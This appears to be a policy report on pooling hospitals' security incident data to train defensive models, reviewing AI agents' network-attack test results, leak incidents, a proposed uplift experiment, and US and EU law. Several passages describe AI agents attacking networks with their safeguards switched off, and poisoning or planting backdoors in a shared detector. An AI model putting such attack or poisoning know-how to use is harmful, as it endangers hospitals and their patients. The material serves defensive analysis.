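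| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These models did not need training on a defenders' pool to get this result. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming and autonomy. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on incident reports would be a poor substitute for these models.

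The tests overstate attackers' chances of success in some respects. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. General models still have limits on real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none rated elite.

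Tests should compare the defensively trained model with the best model that a given attacker can use, which is rarely the best model that exists. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards, and vetting programmes control some access to stronger cyber abilities. Open models have no such controls, because anyone can download and alter them. AISI found that open models lagged the leading models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the leading models' more recent jumps.

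The argument that a shared data pool adds little to attack skills looks mostly right. A small fine-tuned model gives attackers modest uplift now, and that uplift should shrink as open models improve.

### What only the pool holds

The argument is much weaker for facts about particular victims. However skilled a model is, it can't deduce that a particular hospital has a scanner workstation nobody can repair until next year. It would have to find the workstation by probing the hospital's network, which takes time and may set off an alarm. If the pool's reports mention the workstation, anyone who can read them can skip that step.

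| Information in the pool | What a strong general model could do without it | How long it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that members have not repaired | Search one network at a time and risk discovery | Until each member repairs them |
| Victims' configurations, such as their products, accounts and connections | Map a network after getting in | Possibly years, since hospitals replace equipment slowly |
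| Attacks that the shared detector misses | Guess, or test if it can reach a copy of the detector | Until the operator retrains the detector |

Better general models may make this information more valuable to attackers. Imagine a national scheme with 1,000 members, of which 50 have an unrepaired flaw that an AI agent could exploit. At the $168 median from the AISI test, an attacker with $10,000 can afford about 60 attempts. Sixty members chosen at random would include about three with the flaw. With the pool's list, the attacker could go straight to all 50. The stronger the agent, the more each entry on the list is worth, because the agent is more likely to succeed once it knows where to go. (Real attacks would cost a different amount, but the ratio doesn't depend on the price.)

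GAO's assessment describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker used several commercial AI services to make up for a lack of skill and carry out a widespread attack. But the attacker reportedly got into devices with credentials stolen in past incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second check at login.

An operator can keep details of which hospital has which unrepaired flaw out of a shared classifier's training data with little loss of accuracy. Leaving them out of a searchable store is much harder, because hospital staff may want to look them up. Making the model better at refusing harmful requests only partly protects the store, since a thief who copies it can read the details without using the model.

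### What the makers of malware datasets published

Companies and researchers who publish malware datasets have had to judge before each release how much the data would help attackers, and they have set different limits on what they release. SOREL-20M, which the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released in 2020, covers nearly 20 million Windows files. EMBER2024 covers 3.2 million files in six formats.

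| | SOREL-20M | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 9.9 million, altered so that they will not run | Withheld, with code for downloading them from VirusTotal |
| Harmless files | Withheld | Withheld, with the same code |
| Measurements and labels | Published | Published |
| Trained detectors | Published | Published |

Harang and Rudd (2020) withheld the harmless half of the *SOREL-20M* files, citing possible intellectual property concerns. They addressed the danger of the malicious half by changing two values in each file's header.

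In the post announcing the release, Sophos (2020) conceded that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the samples or use them to build tools. It argued mainly that the release would give attackers little extra help, because they had easier, faster and cheaper sources, and getting the samples to run again would take knowledge, skill and time. The samples had also circulated for a while, so Sophos expected most antivirus products to recognise them and the servers behind them to be gone.

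Most of that reasoning still holds, because old malware that many products recognise is of little use to attackers. The part about skill and time has weakened most. Constantin reports that in AISI's tests on Zero Energy the models built or repaired their own tools, and an agent that can do this would have less trouble with a disabled sample than a person did in 2020. But an attacker with such an agent also has less use for the SOREL samples, which date from 2017 to 2019.

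Named outside critics of the release are hard to find, and the published criticism comes from researchers who wanted more released. Harang and Rudd faulted the original EMBER dataset for including only measurements, which kept others from inventing better ones, and for being so small that a basic detector already scored almost perfectly on it. Joyce and colleagues wrote that the latest large collection with both harmless and malicious files was six years old, and that the lack of shared data made detectors difficult to compare. These problems hurt defenders, and any decision to withhold data should take that into account.

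VirusTotal in practice decides who gets working malware through EMBER2024, because the download code needs one of its access keys. Joyce and colleagues did publish, as a separate group, the fingerprints and measurements of malicious files that no antivirus product had flagged at first. An attacker could use this group as a list of tricks that once worked. By the time of the release, however, at least five products flagged each file, so the gaps had at least partly closed. The hospitals' pool would contain gaps that were still open, so public datasets are a poor guide to what the hospitals could safely publish.

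### The missing experiment

The dataset developers reasoned about uplift but did not measure it, and the experiments above did not measure it either. ElZemity and colleagues tested models but did not test attackers using them. AISI tested AI agents as attackers, but its tests did not involve pooled data. To settle the question, a test would need to give the same attackers the same task with and without access to a model trained on pooled data.

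A useful test would need at least three groups. The first would have only a strong general model. The second would also have a model fine-tuned on the shared data pool, and the third would instead have the same model fine-tuned on an equal amount of public security writing. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether an advantage came from the pool or from security training in general. The pool could consist of invented incident reports, some describing weaknesses in the test network, so that researchers could measure how much facts about victims help attackers without exposing real victims.

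The number of attackers needed is a practical obstacle. If 30% succeed without the pooled model and 50% succeed with it, researchers would need about 90 attackers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting 270 skilled people for three groups would be slow and expensive. AI agents would be much cheaper, at about $15,000 per group if each run cost $168, the median in AISI's test.

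Agents create a different problem, because a strong one may already succeed without help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so an experiment there that counted only its successes would show no uplift, whatever the pool contained. To detect uplift with this agent, researchers would have to record how long each attack took, what it cost and whether defenders noticed. The last measure requires a network defended by people or software. Researchers could also use a weaker open model as the attacker, which would be closer to what many criminals can run and would leave room for the pool to raise the success rate.

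## Reported leaks and misuse of shared security data

Shared security data have leaked several times, and some of the operators have explained how, but nobody has measured how much a stolen pool of this data would help attackers. Four incidents are publicly documented well enough to compare. One exposed VirusTotal's customer list, two affected the same US government platform, and one involved advance notice of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

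### VirusTotal's customer list

On 29 June 2023 a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a spreadsheet of the company's paying customers to VirusTotal itself. It listed company names, account group names and the email addresses of group administrators, according to VirusTotal's *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023). Partners and paying customers could open the file, but people with free accounts could not. VirusTotal removed it within an hour.

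SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Provides Clarifications on Data Leak Affecting Premium Accounts* put the number of affected customers at 5,600. The Hacker News' *VirusTotal Data Leak* (2023) reported that they included accounts linked to the FBI, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command, and agencies in Germany, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the UK. The leaked list held no passwords or logs. It would have been useful to attackers mainly for choosing targets for phishing emails, since it identified people who run security accounts at intelligence agencies.

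Removing the file quickly did not fully contain the leak. About three weeks later, journalists knew which agencies were on the list, so somebody had probably kept a copy. VirusTotal published its apology in the same week as the first news reports.

Many VirusTotal customers keep standing searches for files that mention their own domain names, because such files are often part of an attack on them. The leaked spreadsheet matched some of these searches, and the customers who received the alerts told VirusTotal. Each of the ten hospitals could run the same kind of search over the shared pool, looking for its own name and domains in places where they shouldn't be. The operator would have to limit each hospital to its own names, or hospitals could easily use the search to look up one another.

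VirusTotal said that one of its employees caused the leak and that no attacker was involved. It also said the employee had needed the list for work. The company mentioned "new internal processes and technical controls" but did not describe them, so it is unclear what it changed.

### Confidential files on public scanners

VirusTotal's users also make the mistake its employee made. According to The Hacker News, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned organisations in 2022 not to automate uploads of suspicious email attachments to the service, because this could expose sensitive information. Automation makes the problem worse because nobody looks at the file first. A mail filter that forwards everything suspicious could upload a patient's discharge letter that a nurse might have recognised.

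Even a low error rate can result in many confidential uploads. If each hospital's filter forwards 200 attachments a day and 2% of them are genuine confidential documents, each hospital would upload four such documents a day, and the ten together would upload about 14,600 a year.

The German warning names no victims and gives no count, so it shows that officials took the risk seriously but not how often such leaks happen. An organisation that uploads its own secrets by mistake has little reason to announce it, and may never find out. VirusTotal can delete a file on request, but it cannot delete copies that customers have already downloaded or put in a training set.

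### A permissions error at Homeland Security

The Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) is the US Department of Homeland Security's platform for sharing sensitive but unclassified information with other agencies, companies and foreign partners. One section, HSIN-Intel, is restricted to vetted intelligence staff from government agencies, but from 15 March to 11 May 2023 every HSIN user could read it.

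Wainstein (2024), in *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*, acted on an internal inquiry that traced the error to a contract developer who had never worked on HSIN. The developer tried to get rid of a permissions warning by changing the permissions, which opened the section to an "everyone" group. Staff noticed on 9 May while reviewing how customers used the platform.

The inquiry counted 1,525 unauthorised views of 439 intelligence reports.

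| Who viewed the reports | Views | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State and local officials | 524 | 34% |
| Private-sector users | 518 | 34% |
| Federal officials | 437 | 29% |
| Non-US users | 46 | 3% |

These figures overstate the harm in some ways. Most of the government viewers could have applied for access, and many of the others could have received the same intelligence through other parts of HSIN. The viewers also could not download or save the reports, although they could have taken notes. Alger (2025) wrote in *Sensitive Intel Exposed* that the section was open to thousands of users, but that count includes everyone who could have looked, whether or not they did.

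About 39% of the reports concerned cybersecurity, including internet addresses and domains that foreign attackers had used, and failed attempts to connect to government networks. Sharing schemes pool this kind of material, and it made up almost everything the non-US users read.

The department's privacy office had first judged the impact "minimal to low". The intelligence oversight officer then found that the privacy office hadn't reviewed any of the reports, because it believed only HSIN account holders' details were affected. The oversight officer had two fairly junior employees read all 439 reports. They found 29 with information about US citizens, residents or organisations, 13 of which named individuals. One report reproduced a social media post with a police officer's home address and details of the officer's family.

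The reviewers also found 12 cases in which a report named an American but lacked the proper privacy marking. An operator who relied on authors' markings to keep personal information out of a training set would have let nearly all of these names through. Wainstein's remedy for the marking errors was a message to staff explaining the legal categories of personal information. Wainstein left the technology directorate to work out, in its own review, how to prevent similar permission errors.

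The exposure lasted eight weeks because nobody was checking whether the restriction still worked. The hospitals could easily check it by having an account with no special rights try to open a restricted report every day, and raising an alarm if it succeeds. This check would matter even more if the scheme attached an AI assistant to its store of reports. HSIN's users opened reports about 27 times a day on average, one at a time. An assistant with the same faulty permissions could have searched the whole library for anyone who asked.

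### Intruders on the same platform

Attackers broke into the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) in 2026. Security staff had twice dismissed alerts as false alarms, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*. The attackers stole files containing login credentials, which suggests they meant to gain further access. Investigators had not established whether the intruders copied anything else.

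Much less is known about this incident than about the one in 2023. The department described the affected system as an unclassified "legacy" one in a statement quoted by teiss, a security news site. It said it had isolated the system, dealt with the vulnerability and found no sign that the intruders had reached classified networks. It did not name the attackers or the vulnerability there. TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* noted that the platform may hold operational reports from police and emergency teams, and that the department was helping to protect the football World Cup at the time. TechRadar also mentions a 2009 breach through a compromised account.

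Dismissing a genuine alert is an understandable mistake when most alerts are false. If only one alert in eleven is genuine, as in the earlier ten-hospital example, an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right ten times out of eleven. But dismissals can become training data. If an operator had retrained a detector on the analysts' verdicts before anyone discovered the intrusion, the detector would have learned to treat the intruders' activity as harmless, without any attacker having to plant false data.

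### The early leak of the PHP flaws

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP were preparing to release fixes for two critical flaws, each of which could let an outsider run commands on a web server. They had shared the details with close to 100 vendors under an embargo, a short-term arrangement in which recipients agree to keep information secret until a set date, so that everyone could have the fix ready on the same day. The embargo ended a day early.

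According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. The fix stalled for months because the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on one. In August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif each reported that the flaw was exploitable. The table combines the Foundation's account with three others. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) is by a member of that team, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) covers the attackers, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) relays the version of Dan Lorenc, who runs the software distributor Chainguard.

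| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details. Someone makes the first recorded attempts at exploitation |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October | Screenshots and a video of an attack spread. A security company confirms publicly that the flaws are real |
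| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |

Several people broke the embargo, and not all of them knew it existed. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who had posted the reference numbers apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo. The contact remains unidentified. The Foundation said Calif had published the video by mistake and quickly deleted it, but copies were already spreading, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

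Chainguard's early release was deliberate. Lorenc said other vendors in the group had confirmed real attacks, and that embargo rules allow an early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that the vendors had seen only people probing and failing, and the Foundation said it knew of no working exploit at the time of release. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that if probing justified early release, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. Lorenc also says he notified the group immediately, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

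On the published evidence, the Foundation has the better case. An attacker could study Chainguard's version to work out what the fix changed while other distributors were still preparing theirs. Lorenc's more interesting argument is that the flaw took little effort to find. After hearing only that something was coming, Chainguard found it in one night with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt. Lorenc had a decision to defend, but OpenAI's head of cyber research also said that people everywhere began hunting for the flaws as soon as the rumour spread. If a hint is enough to find a flaw, hiding the technical details gives less protection than it used to, and the flaw's existence becomes sensitive information. A hospital that tells the pool only that it is investigating "a problem with our scanner supplier" may give an attacker enough to find the flaw.

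Arghire dates the first attempts to three days before the reference numbers circulated. Someone inside the group may have leaked the flaw, or an outsider may have found it independently, as several research teams had.

The size of the group made a leak likely, just as a larger pool is more likely to include a dishonest member. If each of 100 parties independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. The real leaks weren't independent, because each one gave the remaining vendors less reason to wait.

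Everyone who ran an affected version of PHP was exposed. More than 30 British government services went offline while staff applied the fix, and so did government websites in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France. TechTarget judged that shutdowns would have been inevitable even without the leak, so the leak caused the rush but not all of the disruption. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

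The leaked information was also partly wrong. Daubois found that the rumours were right that the flaws were serious but gave the wrong severity score and software versions, and that the most repeated advice addressed only one of the two flaws. An AI assistant that searched public posts on 20 October would have found this advice and no official notice contradicting it. Its users might have thought they were protected, although nobody had set out to deceive them.

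The Foundation's announced changes mostly concern the slow fix. The security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions, and the Foundation has hired people to handle reports and strengthen the software. The workload will probably make future embargoes harder to keep. Lorenc says Chainguard deals with hundreds of disclosures like this one every day, and the same companies have to keep each one secret.

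### Ordinary failures and trained models

| Incident | Cause | How the public learned | Certainty about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, 2023 | An employee's careless upload | News reports, about three weeks later | High: the company admitted it |
| HSIN, 2023 | A contractor's permissions error | A records request, more than two years later | High: investigators interviewed the developer |
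| HSIN, 2026 | Intruders, after staff dismissed alerts | News reports and an official statement | Low: no named attacker or published method |
| PHP, 2026 | People who spoke or published early | The leak itself was public | Mixed: the source of the first leak is unknown |

Only one of the four incidents began with an intruder. None involved poisoning or a trained model leaking its training data, though in the PHP episode AI was used to find flaws. Differential privacy would not have prevented any of the four, because the data escaped from storage or through people.

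No public case seems to show a deployed security model leaking its training data. Laboratory results make such a leak plausible, so the lack of cases does not prove that models are safe. There may also have been few opportunities for such leaks so far, because the sector centres have not described training models on members' incidents, and security companies mostly use their customers' data to build classifiers.

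### What goes unreported

Each of the known leaks left evidence that people could notice. The VirusTotal spreadsheet set off customers' alerts, and HSIN kept a record of every view. A leak through a model might leave no comparable evidence. If a subscriber asked the hospitals' language model about ransomware and the answer included a victim's name, the question would look ordinary in the log. The victim would learn of the leak only if somebody recognised the name and said so. If the attacker had a private copy of the model, there wouldn't even be a log.

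The number of reported cases therefore depends heavily on how likely each leak is to come to light. If each leak through a model had a 5% chance of ever becoming public, there would be a 60% chance that ten leaks produced no public case, and about a 5% chance that 58 leaks produced none. If the chance of publicity were 50%, five leaks would produce no public case only 3% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the 2023 HSIN exposure suggests the chance could be low. The error affected a government platform and investigators documented it thoroughly, but it became widely known only in September 2025, after a records request by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, and a report in *WIRED*.

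Successful poisoning is probably even harder to detect. In the earlier example, the hospitals' detector caught 99 of 100 malicious files a day, so it missed one a day for ordinary reasons. A miss caused by a planted backdoor would look the same. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the training data, a record of who supplied each entry and a reason to suspect the detector. Staff dealing with an infected hospital are more likely to restore the computers and send the new sample to the operator than to investigate the detector, and attackers have no reason to reveal a backdoor that still works.

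Publicity also depends on who the victims are. The VirusTotal list made news partly because it named intelligence agencies, and the PHP leak partly because government websites went offline. A leak of a small water utility's logs would attract much less attention. Public bodies are probably overrepresented among reported leaks because journalists and researchers can request their records, while a private company that found the same permissions error could fix it without telling anyone unless the law or a contract required disclosure.

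The hospitals could detect leaks more easily by planting a few invented victims in the pool, each with a working email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would show that someone had read the pool or extracted the address from a model trained on it. The operator would have to tell members which records were false so that nobody acted on them. A thief who read the reports without emailing the addresses would still go unnoticed.

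## Laws, sharing agreements and access programmes

The laws, agreements and labels that cover pooled security data mostly control who may receive a record and for what purpose. Few contain any rule about training, although if a hospital found its secrets in the shared model, its lawyers would first ask whether the operator had the right to train on them.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the legal basis for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). As codified, its main section lets any private organisation share threat indicators and defensive measures with any other, or with the government, for a cybersecurity purpose. They may do so even where other laws, including antitrust law, would forbid it. The Act also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing.

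In return, a contributor must look for and remove personal information that has no direct link to the threat, or run software that does so. The duty covers only what the contributor knows to be personal. If a hospital's reviewers miss a nurse's name in a log, the hospital has probably not broken the rule, but a model trained on the log could still memorise the name. Recipients must protect the data from unauthorised access and obey any lawful limit that the contributor places on its use.

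The U.S. Code also sets tighter rules for federal agencies. They may use the information they receive only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes such as fraud and espionage. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules. The information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

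### Whether the Act covers training

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) notes that the Act has no provision on AI. Training a detector on shared indicators is probably still lawful. Private recipients may use indicators to protect their own systems, and may "otherwise" use and retain them for cybersecurity purposes. An agency could probably train a detector too, because cybersecurity is on the closed list of purposes for which it may use indicators. Training a general assistant that its staff also use for other work would be harder to justify.

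The Act requires privacy guidelines that limit how long agencies keep indicators, but it has no rule for a model that has memorised an indicator the agency later deletes.

A larger difficulty is that a detector needs harmless examples as well as malicious ones. The U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018) chapter limits an indicator to information needed to describe or identify a threat, and much of what the ten hospitals would pool doesn't meet that definition.

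| What a hospital might contribute | Does the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| The address of an attacker's server | Yes |
| An unrepaired flaw in a scanner workstation | Yes, because a vulnerability counts as an indicator |
| An account of how intruders got in and what they took | Probably, apart from details that don't help to describe the threat |
| A month of ordinary network logs, as harmless examples | Probably not |
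| Model updates in federated learning | Unclear, because an update describes a model rather than a threat |

For the fourth row, the hospital would still have all its usual privacy duties and face the full risk of a lawsuit. The Act therefore gives the least protection to the largest part of a training set.

Under the Act, sharing an indicator with a private organisation also creates no right to similar information in return. An operator could train a detector on ten hospitals' indicators and sell it back to them, unless their agreement said otherwise. But private recipients must obey the limits contributors set, including a condition that nobody trains a model on an indicator.

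The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), would, as introduced, confirm that the 2015 Act does not rule out AI "developed or strictly deployed for cybersecurity purposes" in the activities it authorises. It would also let contributors use AI to remove personal information, and make clear that companies keep their copyright in what they share with the government. These provisions do not settle whether shared data may be used to train AI. An operator could argue that using AI includes training it, while a contributor could reply that permission to use a tool does not cover building one from other people's records.

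### Lapses, short renewals and the Senate dispute

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 with a ten-year term and then let it lapse. Three articles cover the extensions since then: *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* (Inside Privacy, 2025), *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* (Brown, 2026) and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

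| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress renewed it until 30 September 2026, backdated to the first expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 |

Backdating protected companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, but it could not have helped a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the short renewals and lapses make it difficult to plan. The Act still protects information shared before an expiry, so the operator of a data pool whose records span a lapse would also have to know when each record was shared to tell which ones the law covers.

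The Senate dispute is mostly about online speech rather than information sharing. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to limit government pressure over online speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes him as wanting to stop officials from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". He objects to the past conduct of the agency CISA, which shares an abbreviation with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two ten-year renewals and blames Paul for blocking them. The Trump administration also wants a ten-year renewal. In February 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asked industry to become "an echo chamber up on the Hill", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law* (2026).

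Supporters have turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House version, approved by 216 votes to 212, includes a ten-year renewal (The Record, *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*). The Senate version does not. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House text (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Democrats won the Senate two days later, so Paul will lose the committee chair in January, a few weeks after the law is due to expire.

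### Did the lapses reduce sharing?

Nobody seems to have measured how the 2025 lapse affected sharing, and opinions conflict. The Record wrote that the lapse left federal officials unaware of the full scope of digital threats. Computer Weekly judged that the effect appeared limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among companies that already shared, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged others from starting. His account deserves more weight than the other two because he runs a sharing scheme and would gain from a stronger law, so he had a reason to report more damage than he did.

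But his members are security companies with lawyers and long-standing agreements. A group of ten hospitals deciding whether to begin is the kind of newcomer he thought the uncertainty might put off, and schemes that never started don't appear in any count.

The AIS totals could provide a partial test, but the latest audit stops at the end of 2024. Even monthly figures for the first gap, which lasted six weeks, would be hard to interpret because it coincided with a government shutdown. A fall might reflect absent federal staff rather than legal caution. One platform supplied most of the 2024 entries, so a single decision by that platform could also hide changes in what other organisations shared. An auditor would learn more by counting how many separate organisations contributed before, during and after the gap.

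The Congressional Research Service expected the technical system to survive if the Act expired, because the Department of Homeland Security had begun to build it under earlier powers. It was more concerned that companies would become less willing to share, and that the market for security services might collapse without the Act's explicit permissions. The market did not collapse during a six-week lapse, but this is weak evidence about a permanent lapse because most companies probably expected Congress to restore the law.

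### The planned AI information-sharing centre

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies and agencies would use it to share threat intelligence and information about vulnerabilities and incidents involving AI systems.

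In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan for an AI information-sharing centre as a "pre-decisional memo" with no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already do. No launch seems to have followed. In January 2025 CISA had already published a playbook for government, industry and foreign partners to share AI security information voluntarily (CISA, 2025). In October 2026 President Trump announced a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible part in it.

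The centre covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether its members could train defensive models on what they exchange. Settling this before the first member joins would be easier than renegotiating with everyone afterwards.

### Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse on 2 June 2026. The White House (2026) announced on 14 July that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was already taking in reports of software flaws and ranking them. The Treasury manages it, according to CyberScoop. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Secretary of Defense and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency among the other officials involved.

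Under the order, AI companies, or companies that use their models, would test software for flaws, software makers would write the fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure would install them. The clearinghouse would also coordinate scanning, so that several agencies don't look for the same flaws.

The Gold Eagle Initiative has published few rules. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), listed what the announcement left out, including who may take part, how long findings stay secret, what participants may tell their own customers and whether anyone must install a fix. The announcement also has no safeguards for the stored data and no terms for AI companies whose models analyse it. An AI company that kept a list of unrepaired flaws for training would hold the most dangerous kind of pooled information.

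The secrecy period matters because embargoes can fail, as the PHP one did. If each flaw that passed through a clearinghouse had a 5% chance of leaking before its fix was ready, the chance of at least one leak among 50 flaws would be 92%.

The 2015 Act may not fully protect companies that report to Gold Eagle. A software flaw counts as an indicator, so the Act's limits on federal use should apply. But protection from lawsuits depends partly on how a company sends the information, and the Act makes a Department of Homeland Security system the standard electronic channel. The President can designate another agency, though not the Department of Defense or the National Security Agency, after certifying to Congress that this is necessary, but the White House announcement contains no such designation. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so companies that report through it are probably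 protected from lawsuits. That protection is less certain for a bank that reports a flaw straight to the Treasury, and one of the Treasury's bureaus supervises national banks.

Outside experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide which fixes to install first. Siskind and Ummettala warned that a single store of flaws would attract attackers. That concern is harder to answer, because the store becomes both more useful and more attractive to attackers as it grows. Strict access controls would reduce the danger, but the government has not published any.

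### Sharing labels

In their daily work, security teams rely more on the Traffic Light Protocol than on statutes. The protocol is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Version 2.0, from 2022, has four labels and a stricter variant of one of them.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the original exchange |
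| Amber + Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community |
| Clear | Anyone |

Traffic Light Protocol labels set out who may see information but don't cover training on it. The standard leaves the labels' use in automated exchanges to whoever designs the exchange. This gap matters because a fine-tuned language model can repeat an Amber report to someone who was never entitled to read it. A security company might argue that its model's subscribers are its clients, but the Amber label would still cover only those clients who needed to know.

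A cautious operator would give the model the strictest label found in its training data, in line with the Australian agency's advice on AI output. That would make most models unusable, because one Red report among a thousand would limit the model to the few people who exchanged it.

Sorting the reports by label first works better. Suppose the hospitals hold 1,000 reports, of which 700 are labelled Green or Clear, 250 Amber and 50 Red. The operator could fine-tune a model on the 700, put the 250 in a searchable store that checks each reader's access rights, and leave out the 50. The drawback is that victims tend to put the strictest labels on attacks that are still under way, and these are the attacks other members most need to know about.

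Adding a training label would not be difficult. Some teams already use a companion scheme, the Permissible Actions Protocol, to limit what recipients may do with an indicator, such as looking it up on an outside service. A rule on training would fit beside those limits.

In May 2025 the National Security Agency and its partners published guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* summarises its recommendations, which include tracking where data came from, encrypting it and checking that nobody has altered it. These measures would help the hospitals' operator guard against poisoning and theft. The guidance is voluntary, and it assumes that the organisation already has the right to use the data.

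### European rules

A European hospital would need a legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for any use of personal data. Recital 49, one of the regulation's introductory passages, recognises network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The recital isn't limited to information that describes a threat, so it can cover logs that the 2015 Act leaves out. But a hospital would struggle to show that a detector strictly needs staff names when masked logs would work. Patient records are also subject to a separate, stricter rule for health data, which the recital does not lift.

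In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The board said authorities may consider evidence that a model resists extraction and membership inference.

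The experiments on memorisation therefore become legal evidence. A model that revealed a third of the phone numbers that appeared only once in its training data, as in the Enron test, would clearly fail. The case for a classifier that returns only a score would be much stronger. Differential privacy should help, but the board did not say what value of ε would be enough, so operators must argue each case.

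The opinion also gave improving threat detection as an example of a possible legitimate interest, which is encouraging for a defensive model. But if the training was unlawful, authorities may order the deletion of the dataset or of the model itself. If one hospital contributed patient data without a legal ground, all ten could lose their detector.

These rules protect people, not organisations. If the hospitals' model disclosed that a particular hospital had paid a ransom, without naming anyone, the GDPR would give the hospital little protection. The hospital would have to rely on its contract with the operator.

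The rules have since loosened a little. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board, that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. If hospitals replaced account names with codes and kept the key, the data might therefore not be personal for an operator that received them. The operator would have to be unable to guess whose account each code stood for, which is difficult to ensure when a log shows who works nights in a small ward. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar distinction into the GDPR and confirming that AI development can be a legitimate interest.

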